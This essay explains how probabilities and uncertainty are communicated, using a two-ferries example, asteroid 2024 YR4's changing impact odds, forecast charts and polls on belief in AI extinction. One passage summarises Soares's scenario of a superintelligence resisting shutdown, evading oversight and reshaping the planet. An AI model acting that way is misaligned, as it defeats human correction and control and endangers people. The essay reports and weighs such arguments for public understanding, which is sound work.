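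Second-order uncertainty is doubt about what the probability should be. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles et al., 2019) illustrates it with a coin that has been flipped and covered. The chance of heads is one half, but that figure is slightly doubtful. A coin that starts heads-up lands heads about 51% of the time, and an American penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only about 20% of the time. If a trickster supplied the coin, it may have two heads. The review distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns a fact, number or hypothesis, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind it.

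### Two ferries

Suppose an old ferry has made 10,000 crossings and arrived late on 1,000 of them. A new ferry has no record. One engineer thinks it will be late on 1% of crossings, another thinks 19%, and a passenger finds them equally credible. Her probability that the new ferry will be late tomorrow is the average, 10%, the same as for the old one.

A ticket that pays £10 if tomorrow's ferry is late is worth £1 to her for either ferry, provided she cares only about expected winnings. The engineers' disagreement doesn't change that value, but it greatly affects what she should think once she learns whether the ferry was late.

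| What she has seen | Old ferry: chance of delay next time | New ferry: chance of delay next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| One late crossing | 10% | 18.1% |
| One punctual crossing | 10% | 9.1% |
| 20 punctual crossings in a row | 10% | 1.3% |

A late crossing was 19 times as probable on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's, so after seeing one she should give the pessimist a weight of 95%. Her probability that the next crossing will be late is then 0.95 × 19% + 0.05 × 1% = 18.1%. One late crossing would hardly change an estimate based on a record of 10,000 crossings.

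The odds already differ for bets on more than one crossing. The chance that the old ferry is late twice running is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. For the new ferry it is the average of 0.01% and 3.61%, or 1.81%, because a first delay makes a second more likely. If she can put off buying a season ticket for a month, she will learn a lot about the new ferry in that time and almost nothing about the old one.

### Why the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 rose and then vanished

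In early 2025, astronomers had to explain a probability that kept changing. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed closest to Earth. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and will come close again on 22 December 2032. The early figures below come from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, and most of the others come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

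| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | |
| 28 January | 1.2% | |
| Early February | 2.3% | |
| 18 February | 3.1% | |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After more observations in May | Ruled out | 4.3% |
| 5 March 2026 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

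The asteroid was on one path the whole time. What changed was how precisely astronomers knew that path. They calculate an impact probability roughly as follows:

1. They measure the asteroid's position in the sky on as many nights as they can. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data.
2. They calculate where each of those orbits leads in 2032. A tiny difference in speed now becomes a large difference in position after eight years, so the possible positions spread out along a thin strip of space.
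3. They work out what share of the possible orbits hit the target, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. For the Moon, *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports a simulation in which 426 of 10,000 sampled orbits ended in an impact, or 4.26%.
4. New measurements rule out some of the orbits, and the strip gets shorter.

Each time the strip shrinks, Earth fills a larger share of it, as long as Earth is still inside. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained this on the day of the peak and added that the probability would quickly drop to zero if Earth fell outside the strip.

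A simplified version shows why a rise is normal even for an asteroid that will miss. If the strip is a line of 80 slots, each as wide as Earth, with Earth in one of them, and the asteroid is equally likely to pass through any slot, the chance of impact is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. New observations then show which quarter of the line the asteroid will pass through. One time in four, that quarter includes Earth, and the chance of impact rises to 1 in 20, or 5%. Otherwise it falls to zero. Most asteroids that reach 5% still miss, and another round of observations would take the chance to either 20% or zero.

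The February figures followed this pattern. A full moon prevented any observations for about a week from 9 February, and afterwards the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed larger telescopes (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). NASA's 3.1% came from adding just two new measurements. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's estimate (ESA, 2025, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*). On 8 March the monitoring centres formally excluded an impact with Earth (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*).

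### Was 3.1% a mistake?

The fall to zero doesn't show that 3.1% was wrong, because about 97 in 100 asteroids with that probability should turn out to be harmless.

A well-founded probability also can't be expected to rise or fall on average. In the line of slots, a one-in-four chance of 5% and a three-in-four chance of zero average to 1.25%, the starting probability. If astronomers had expected the next observations to raise the figure on average, they should have raised it already. It follows that a probability of *p* has at most a *p*/*q* chance of ever reaching a higher value *q*. From 3.1%, the chance of ever reaching 31% is at most one in ten. People often extrapolate from a run of increases, but such a run is no reason to expect a further increase.

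Astronomers can even forecast how their own estimate will change. On 4 February 2025, Farnocchia showed other asteroid specialists simulations of the coming weeks (*Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, 2025). The probability was likely to drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it would exceed 20%. This forecast helped people decide what to do. The next day, a forum of space agencies judged it premature to recommend a mission to deflect the asteroid. It planned to reconsider at the end of April or in early May, when the asteroid would fade from view, and Borzych reports that waiting until then would have lost little time. If the 3% had been like the old ferry's 10%, the agencies would have gained nothing by waiting.

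A probability estimate can stay steady without being well informed. Asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view before astronomers could determine whether it would hit the Moon. ESA's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon?* (2025) explained that the impact probability of about 4% would stay the same until 2028 unless the James Webb Space Telescope could see the asteroid sooner. The estimate then held steady for months because nobody could collect new evidence.

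Webb found the asteroid in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check the probability. It measures the asteroid's 2032 position along one line through space, and an impact requires a value between 257,870 and 260,500 km. The old estimate was 269,000 km with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 23,000 km. A bell curve with those values has about 4.2% of its area in the impact range. The new estimate was 280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km, so the nearest edge of the range is about 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre.

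The new position differed from the previous best estimate by only half of that estimate's standard deviation, so the old calculation was good. But if Webb had found, with the same precision, that the asteroid was headed for the middle of the impact zone, the probability would have risen from about 4% to about 93%. NASA (2026) noted that the update reflected better precision rather than a shift in the asteroid's path.

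The asteroid complicates the contrast between the two ferries, because its 3.1% came from well-tested physics yet changed almost a thousandfold within days. A probability can be uncertain because the evidence for it is weak or because new evidence is likely to change it, and one can be true without the other. The evidence on AI extinction is weak and experts disagree widely, but nobody can name an observation due next month that would settle the question.

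### Ways of expressing the doubt

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, has faced this problem in hundreds of assessments a year. Its advice to staff, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), lists eight ways to express uncertainty in an assessment. They range from a plain conclusion with no uncertainty to a full probability distribution and beyond. Warnings about catastrophes mostly use simpler methods, each of which leaves something out.

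**A range of probabilities.** For the new ferry, the passenger could say "between 1% and 19%". This shows that the estimate is rough, but not which values are more plausible. A reader would probably assume that the middle of the range is the best guess, although nobody in this case believes it. Readers also need to know whether the ends are the most extreme opinions or the limits of, say, a 90% interval. Without a best estimate, a range lets the ferry company quote 1% and its rival quote 19%.

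**A separate rating of the evidence.** The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, on a scale from "very low" to "very high" that reflects how much evidence supports a finding and how well the evidence agrees. American intelligence analysts similarly may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The separation is useful because "unlikely, with low confidence" and "unlikely, with high confidence" call for different responses. But readers of "10%, low confidence" can't tell whether the right figure might be 2% or 40%. A rating can also mislead them about how long an estimate will last. The astronomers' 3.1% changed within a day, but they could fairly have claimed high confidence in it, and many readers would then have expected it to last longer.

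**A spread of expert answers** shows disagreement directly, but agreement may only mean that the experts share their data and assumptions. On 18 February, NASA gave 3.1%, ESA 2.8% and NEODyS, an Italian monitoring centre, 2.3%. All three relied on much the same observations, so this range did not show how far the estimate might move, and by the next day it had moved outside the range. In late January, their estimates had ranged from 0.5% to 0.99%. The centres compared how each weighted the data and agreed, according to Farnocchia, that small differences were acceptable but that they should all cross 1% at the same time. Crossing 1% triggered an international warning, so the agreement probably prevented confusion, but it also means that their figures were not entirely independent.

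**A verbal caveat** such as "This estimate is very uncertain" is honest and easy to write, but it doesn't show how wrong the number could be or in which direction. It is also easy to lose, because someone who shortens a text will often cut the caveat before the claim. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, based on confidential assessments that contained warnings about the limits of the intelligence. As van der Bles and colleagues recount, the later Butler Review found no deliberate distortion, but considered it a serious weakness that the dossier had not made those warnings clear enough.

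A scenario without a probability describes how a disaster would unfold, so readers can examine each step. This may be the best option when nobody can defend a number, but readers can't tell from it whether the danger is remote or pressing. In early 2025, NASA decided not to publicise the specific places that the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit. Its officials reasoned that a map of threatened regions would leave out the much larger area of space where the asteroid could pass safely.

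Farnocchia's simulations suggest that forecasters could also say how their estimate may change. In early February 2025, an official could have written: "The chance of impact is about 2%. Observations over the next two months will probably reduce it to almost nothing, but they could raise it above 20%." This gives readers a reason not to panic or lose interest. The method works only when people know what evidence is coming and roughly how precise it will be. Even without that knowledge, an AI researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction could say which results would make her double or halve it.

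### How readers respond

Many scientists and officials fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent, encourage critics and reduce trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that openness could build trust instead. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues found little research on how stating uncertainty affects audiences. The existing studies suggested that the effects are not necessarily bad, although they varied with the person and the format.

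In 2020, van der Bles and three co-authors published five experiments, one of them run on the BBC News website. They gave people facts on topics such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than as a numerical range. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a range. But a migration figure describes something that has already happened and that statisticians can count. A range for the probability of a future catastrophe is harder to understand and might affect trust differently.

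Ranges may also increase worry. In 2011, Paul Han and colleagues gave adults hypothetical estimates of their own risk of bowel cancer, some as a single figure and others as a range. The ranges caused more worry, particularly among less optimistic people and when the range appeared as text instead of a picture. Perhaps readers concentrate on the upper end. If so, a writer who replaces "10%" with "2–30%" may alarm people even though the writer doesn't think the risk is any higher. Stating the best estimate as well would then give readers another number to focus on.

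False precision can also make a speaker less credible. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews research in which people generally trust numbers more than words, because numbers suggest measurement and expertise. But listeners' preference for numbers weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely. David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten have proposed that an estimate should be only as precise as the knowledge behind it. By that principle, readers would be right to distrust an exact figure for something nobody can calculate, such as "a 10.4% chance of extinction".

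EFSA's guidance gives separate instructions for audiences at three levels of expertise, but Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on how best to communicate uncertainty was limited and that some of the advice rests on judgement. EFSA's own focus groups and online survey had design weaknesses. The guidance also recommends research into whether the format affects people's decisions. This research would include the officials who manage risks, since they may draw different conclusions than the public does from the same information.

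The wording of a sentence can also show what kind of uncertainty the speaker has in mind. Teigen describes research by Ülkümen and colleagues, who found that "chance" and "likely" tend to suggest randomness in the world, while "sure" and "confident" suggest limits to what somebody knows. "The asteroid has a 3% chance of hitting Earth" therefore sounds as if chance will decide the outcome in 2032. "We are 97% sure that it will miss, and we expect to know more within weeks" gives the same probability but makes clear that the asteroid's course is already set and that the number will change as astronomers learn more.

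## How a probability comes to be heard as certainty

People can hear even a carefully worded probability as a statement that something will happen. Sometimes readers simplify it themselves, and sometimes people leave out an "if" when they repeat it. But some speakers are almost certain, and an audience that hears them that way has understood them correctly.

### Weather charts

In a deterministic construal error, someone mistakes a picture of uncertainty for a picture of something definite. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe discovering this error by accident while testing a temperature forecast. The forecast gave best estimates of the daytime high and night-time low. A bracket around each estimate showed the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a key explained this in simple words, 36% of participants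 thought the top of the bracket was the daytime high and the bottom was the night-time low.

The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred edges and a key inside the chart, but none of these helped. They also replaced the bracket with a plus-or-minus figure, but some people still got the wrong answer, even though doing so required arithmetic. When the researchers gave the same information as text, without the picture, 94% identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

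Experts make similar mistakes. In a study that Joslyn and Savelli review, a third of the professional weather forecasters shown a chart of the probability of rain took deeper red to mean heavier rain. Joslyn and Savelli suggest that people find one outcome easier to think about than several, and settle on the easier reading before they notice the other. Habit probably matters too, since weather maps often use colour to show amounts.

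Participants knew that forecasts can be wrong, and those who saw a single temperature with no range expected a larger error than those who saw the range. But many didn't realise that the bracket represented this uncertainty. Similarly, a chart that shades more probable AI risks a deeper red could easily lead readers to think those risks are deadlier.

### Thirty per cent of what?

Text can also mislead. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what a forecast with that wording means. The choices were that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time tomorrow, or in 30% of the region tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the first. About two-thirds of people in New York chose it, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where "30% of the time" was the most common answer.

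Both wrong answers treat rain as certain and leave open only when or where it will fall. But the mistake seems to have made little difference to what people would do. Those who correctly chose "days" would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the chance of rain reached an average of 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region".

The survey may also exaggerate the confusion, because some people may have rejected "30% of the days like tomorrow" for its odd wording. When people explained the forecast in their own words, they often repeated the probability. A young woman in Athens gave a good definition: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

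Gigerenzer and colleagues blame misunderstandings of a "30% chance of rain" on forecasts that don't specify what the 30% is a percentage of, leaving listeners to guess. Several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists were predicting rain. Someone who made the same mistake with one researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from AI would conclude that one AI researcher in ten is certain AI will kill everyone.

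Journalists sometimes remove the probability. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that the media in his country dislike uncertain predictions, so reporters convert his percentages into "it will rain or it will not rain".

### An 87% chance of winning

An election forecast can report a candidate's expected share of the vote or her chance of winning, and the two numbers can be very different. Suppose a forecast puts her expected share at 55%, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. If the possible results follow a bell curve, her chance of getting more than half the vote is about 87%.

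In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected vote share, some her chance of winning, and some both. The table gives the average answers when she led by this amount.

| What people saw | Share of the vote they expected | Chance of winning they gave her |
|---|---|---|
| She will get 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
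| She has an 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide, and across the whole experiment they were also more certain who would win. This was partly because some confused the chance of winning with the share of the vote. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same figure for the candidate's share of the vote.

Participants put the candidate's chance of winning at 69.9% when the forecast gave her 87%, so they did not hear the forecast as certainty. The 87% still made the race look more settled than the 55% did. Throughout the experiment, participants' answers were closer to even odds than the forecasts were. The lowest chance tested was 13%, but if people treat a 10% chance of extinction in the same way, they will overestimate it without thinking extinction is certain.

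In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Each player belonged to a team, could pay $1 to vote for it, and gained $2 if it won or lost $2 if it didn't. A forecast 20 points from even odds reduced voting by 3.4%, and one 40 points from even odds reduced it by 6.9%. Changes in the expected share of the vote had no detectable effect. The players had attended to the probability, and most could repeat it correctly afterwards, so misremembering doesn't explain the result. Evidently, a forecast can make voting seem less worthwhile even when nobody mistakes it for a certainty.

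### Expecting an estimate to keep rising

People who see a forecast change may expect it to keep moving in the same direction. In one experiment, 62 students in Oslo read that a climate scientist now gave a 70% probability to a given rise in temperature by 2100. Some learned that her earlier figure had been 60%, and others that it had been 80%. When asked to guess what she would say in ten years' time, those told 60% gave an average of 75.4%, and those told 80% gave an average of 62.2%.

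The best guess for both groups was 70%. As with the asteroid's 3.1%, a past change was no reason to expect another in the same direction. People often change their minds too slowly, so a first step may well lead to a second, which is one defence of the students. But when 243 Americans read similar forecasts, most of them continued the trend even if the forecaster was a computer program, which would not revise slowly out of pride. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, report that this "trend effect" persists when people think about the forecast more deliberately.

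The AI researchers' median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Someone who expects the rise to continue will predict 15% or 20% next, and may come to see 10% as a step towards 100%. The experiments were about climate forecasts, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for AI, but the mistake would be the same, because the new estimate already takes into account whatever caused the rise.

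### The missing "if"

Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but very few travellers die of it because few catch it. A doctor can therefore say "if you develop symptoms, you will die" to a patient whose overall risk is tiny. A patient who remembers only "you will die" may mistake that tiny risk for certain death.

Let E be the catastrophe and C the condition. The overall probability of E is

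P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C).

This is the formula used earlier for loss of control and extinction, but here P(E | C) is close to 1. Suppose four researchers agree that the chance of human extinction is 95% if anyone builds a superintelligence this decade without a reliable way of aligning it, and 0.5% if nobody does. They disagree only about how likely somebody is to build one. These numbers are invented.

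| Researcher | P(C): somebody builds it | P(E): extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 5.2% |
| Ben | 20% | 19.4% |
| Chloe | 55% | 52.5% |
| Dev | 80% | 76.1% |

For Ben, the sum is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.005 × 0.80 = 19.4%. All four can sincerely say "if anyone builds it, we will almost certainly die". A reporter who drops the "if" clause makes Anna sound as though she expects to die this decade, when she thinks humanity has about a 95% chance of avoiding extinction.

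Dropping the condition also hides what the speaker wants people to do. With these numbers, lowering the chance that somebody builds the system by one percentage point lowers the chance of extinction by almost as much. Anna and Dev might therefore support the same ban, though Dev would presumably feel more urgency.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about building superintelligence with anything like present methods before anyone has solved alignment. Its title implies that P(E | C), the probability that everyone dies if someone builds such a system, is about 1. The title gives no probability that anyone will build one, and no date.

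In a 2026 podcast interview, Soares said there was a "more than 50%" chance that humanity doesn't have another decade, according to Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’*. This is consistent with "everyone dies", though it may look weaker because it is an overall probability for a fixed period. If a superintelligence had a 95% chance of killing everyone, and other causes added almost nothing, a total above 50% would require a chance of more than about 53% that somebody builds one in time. Soares can still think it quite possible that governments will stop anyone from building one, or that the technology will take longer than ten years. Mint also reports that he doesn't consider extinction inevitable.

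A higher figure had circulated the year before in Mail.ru's *The Times*, a Russian news item based on a report in the British newspaper. *The Times* opens by saying that Soares puts the probability of extinction from AI at 95% or more. The next paragraph adds his condition, that the world goes on developing AI at the current pace. A reader who stops after the opening sentence would mistake a warning about a course that people could still change for a prediction of near-certain extinction.

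Soares may also have sounded more certain than he is when he told the interviewer that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for about a decade. A person can think something is 55% likely, but usually has to either act on it or not, so the choice can look like a sign of firm conviction. Someone who thinks he will probably be dead within ten years might reasonably stop saving without being sure of it.

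### From "if" to "I expect" to "could"

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. In his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." His next sentence was "If that happens then most people could die."

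These two sentences contain three steps, and he expresses each with a different degree of confidence.

| Step | His wording | What it implies about the probability |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligence without more robust alignment | "If" | Nothing |
| They permanently lose control of it | "I expect" | More than 50%, given the first step |
| Most people die | "could" | Only that it is above zero, given the second |

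He used strong words about losing control, but wrote only that the deaths "could" happen. He also wrote "most people", not "everyone". A headline such as "OpenAI board member expects superintelligence to kill us" would move "expects" from the second step, losing control, to the third, the deaths, and leave out the first step.

The probability of deaths by this route is the product of the probabilities of the three steps. With invented values of 20%, 80% and 30%, it is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 4.8%. With 60%, 95% and 90%, it is 51.3%. His wording is compatible with both results, so we can't tell from the two sentences whether he thinks most people will probably die.

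In a footnote, Christiano puts the "all-things-considered risk" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these numbers express his subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise model. The footnote is attached to a sentence about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", so he probably meant that outcome rather than extinction.

If so, the chance that people build an inadequately aligned superintelligence in time to lose control of it within three years is at most 30%. "I expect" means a probability of at least 50% for the second step, so a higher chance of the first would put the chance of both above 15%. Christiano apparently thinks the first step probably won't happen within three years, but is fairly confident about what would follow if it did. His numbers also imply that the annual risk is growing. A steady 4% a year would come to 11.5% over three years,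 so to reach 15% the risk must average about 5.9% a year in the second and third years.

Axios quoted the two sentences accurately, with both "if"s, but left out the 4% and the 15%. Readers of that article learned what Christiano expects in a particular situation, but not how probable he thinks that situation is. Many of them had just read Hubinger's ">10%" and may well have assumed that Christiano was the more pessimistic of the two. Their estimates can't be used to check this, because they cover different outcomes and different periods.

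### Speakers who are nearly certain

A strong statement is sometimes an accurate report of a strong belief, rather than a moderate claim that has lost its qualifications. An engineer who is convinced that a balcony will fall should tell the people on it "this will fall", because "there may be some concerns about the balcony" would misreport what she believes. If Yudkowsky and Soares think that an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, "everyone dies" describes their belief better than a cautious phrase would. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* says that their book warns of AI that "could develop unintended objectives that ultimately threaten human survival". That sounds more measured, but it misreports their view by turning a near-certainty into a possibility.

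IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* summarises Soares's reasons for the belief. He thinks a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and, without hating people, treat them as obstacles if they tried to limit it or switch it off. It could evade oversight, improve itself, build its own infrastructure and eventually reshape the planet until it was uninhabitable. Companies are competing to build such systems, so each has a reason to go ahead before anyone has solved alignment.

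The main reply, in the same article, is that scenarios of this kind rest on two unproven assumptions: that AI will one day outwit people, and that its goals will conflict with theirs. The first assumption affects P(C), so a person who doubts that AI will ever outwit people can accept the book's title without being worried. To reject the title itself, a critic has to attack the second assumption or argue that people could stop a hostile superintelligence. IBTimes UK reports that analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued something like the latter. They concluded that an AI would need four distinct capabilities to threaten extinction, and that the threat would develop slowly enough for people to respond.

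Long arguments also give us reason to be wary of near-certainty. If a conclusion needs four steps and each has a 95% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole argument has only about an 81% chance (0.95⁴). A defender of the book could answer that its conclusion doesn't depend on a single chain. If almost any objective would bring a superintelligence into conflict with people, many routes lead to disaster, and blocking one barely lowers the probability of disaster. The real disagreement seems to be whether disaster needs several things to go wrong, which gives a moderate probability, or survival needs several things to go right, which gives a high one. Nobody can settle this by counting cases, because we have never observed a superintelligence, and "almost certainly" requires more confidence in the second view than the evidence seems to support.

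None of that makes Yudkowsky and Soares insincere. But someone who puts the probability at 10% and says "AI is going to kill us all" to get more attention is misreporting their own belief, even if the cause is good. They also make it harder for people who do believe the claim to be taken seriously, since an audience that has learned to discount strong words will discount theirs too.

### "Doomer", "inevitable" and "by default"

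Some common words leave it unclear whether a speaker is nearly certain or only worried. "Doomer" sounds like someone who expects doom, but Mint defines "AI doomerism" as the belief that superintelligent AI "could pose an existential threat", which would include anyone who puts the risk at 1%. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that people had called Christiano a "former AI doomer". It quoted his estimate of a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, which means he thought this would probably not happen. He had also spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, but that figure is conditional on AI reaching that level. We can infer little about what he or Soares expects from a label that covers them both.

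"Inevitable" is a stronger claim than "almost certain". A catastrophe is inevitable only if it will happen whatever anyone does. A driver heading for a cliff with her foot on the accelerator is almost certain to go over if she carries on, but she can still brake. Soares takes a similar view of extinction, since he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and thinks that this could prevent it. Someone who calls extinction "inevitable" when they mean "very probable unless we stop" implies that stopping would not help.

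"By default" has the opposite problem, because people easily miss that it states a condition. "By default, superintelligence kills everyone" means that it does so unless somebody takes steps to prevent it. Hearers can mistake this for an unconditional forecast, but people often change defaults. Houses are unheated by default, for example, but most people in cold countries heat theirs. The phrase also doesn't specify which steps count. One speaker may mean a world where nobody works on safety, and another may mean the present world, with its current research and regulation. If both say that the default outcome is extinction, the second is making a far more alarming claim.

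## Effects of catastrophe warnings on belief, trust and action

A majority of Americans now tell pollsters that AI may destroy humanity. It is harder to find out how likely they think this is, whether recent warnings persuaded them, and what they would do about it.

### What pollsters asked

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in late October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for people to control. As explained earlier, AI could become too advanced for people to control without destroying humanity.

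Two polls followed the warnings of September 2026. Public First questioned 2,064 adults for POLITICO on 13–15 September, less than a week after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) lists the answers. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The table compares both polls with a large 2023 survey by YouGov and one by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI. Quotation marks show the pollster's wording.

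| Poll | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Advanced AI does significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards" | Half said very likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
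| POLITICO, September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI someday destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Quinnipiac's total of 73% is the highest, but its question is also the easiest to agree with. People can be concerned about something they think is very unlikely, as parents are about kidnapping, and "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will destroy". One commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion, thought the wording of YouGov's concern question probably biased the answers. The Future of Life Institute's question is conditional, so a person could answer "very likely" and still expect safeguards to prevent the harm.

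Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* takes its figure from the POLITICO poll. The 63% includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%. Neither total is wrong, but a reader who sees only the headline can't tell that "moderate" was the most common of the three answers it combines.

SmarterArticles says belief rose "on cue" after the September warnings, but comparing 53% with 63% can't show a rise, because the two pollsters asked different questions and offered different answers. Measuring a change requires repeating the same question. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September the figure was 53%. These results show no sudden turn against AI, though the question wasn't about extinction. On YouGov's extinction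 question, concern fell from 46% in 2023 to 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reports, and YouGov then found it rising again after March 2025.

### Why "somewhat likely" can't become a percentage

Other answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll cast doubt on whether most Americans think the chance of AI destroying humanity is above 50%. Android Central reports that 61% also considered it likely that AI would keep getting better without ever overtaking people in intelligence. Since 63% thought it likely that AI would outgrow human control, at least 24% of respondents (63 + 61 − 100) must have called both likely. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI could escape control without being more intelligent than people, but many people who tick "somewhat likely" probably mean something closer to "I can see that happening".

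The LEAP survey results are also hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "likely". The public gave only a 35% chance of a much smaller AI disaster by 2050, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If most Americans really put the destruction of humanity above 50%, they would be giving the far worse outcome the higher probability. The comparison is rough because the samples and periods differ.

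The percentage of people who choose an answer also doesn't measure the probability they have in mind. If 53% of residents call a flood "somewhat likely", they might all mean 10% or all mean 70%, and the pollster would report 53% either way. Researchers who want to know that probability have to ask for a number, and then they face the problems with small numbers described earlier.

### Belief without action

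SmarterArticles asks why so many people say that AI may destroy humanity and then carry on as before. Its most exact measure of this gap is a London march by the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug, which drew around 300 people. But the march was on 28 February 2026, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show that his warning failed to move anyone. Respondents to a Gallup survey that March couldn't choose AI as a worry because, as the essay notes, it wasn't among the 16 listed.

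Using a chatbot is weak evidence of disbelief too. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 58% of adults had used one, and 85% of those had found it helpful. A person who gives up ChatGPT loses something useful and makes almost no difference to whether a laboratory builds superintelligence. One person's sacrifice also does little to reduce many other shared dangers, which is why people often look to governments to deal with them.

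On that measure, Americans are less passive. In the POLITICO poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. When it offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Supporting a policy in a poll requires nothing more of respondents and may not affect how they vote.

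People's trust in the speaker may also matter. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 24% said they had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the POLITICO poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% considered the warnings marketing. Many Americans apparently think these leaders mean what they say about extinction but still don't trust them, perhaps because the leaders keep building the technology.

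### Warnings about extinction and warnings about jobs

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 PNAS paper. In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

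This is good evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds between concern about extinction and concern about other harms. It doesn't settle whether extinction takes parliamentary time or newspaper space away from other harms, because time and space are limited in a way a respondent's concern is not. The experiments also measured what people felt shortly after reading a few headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect.

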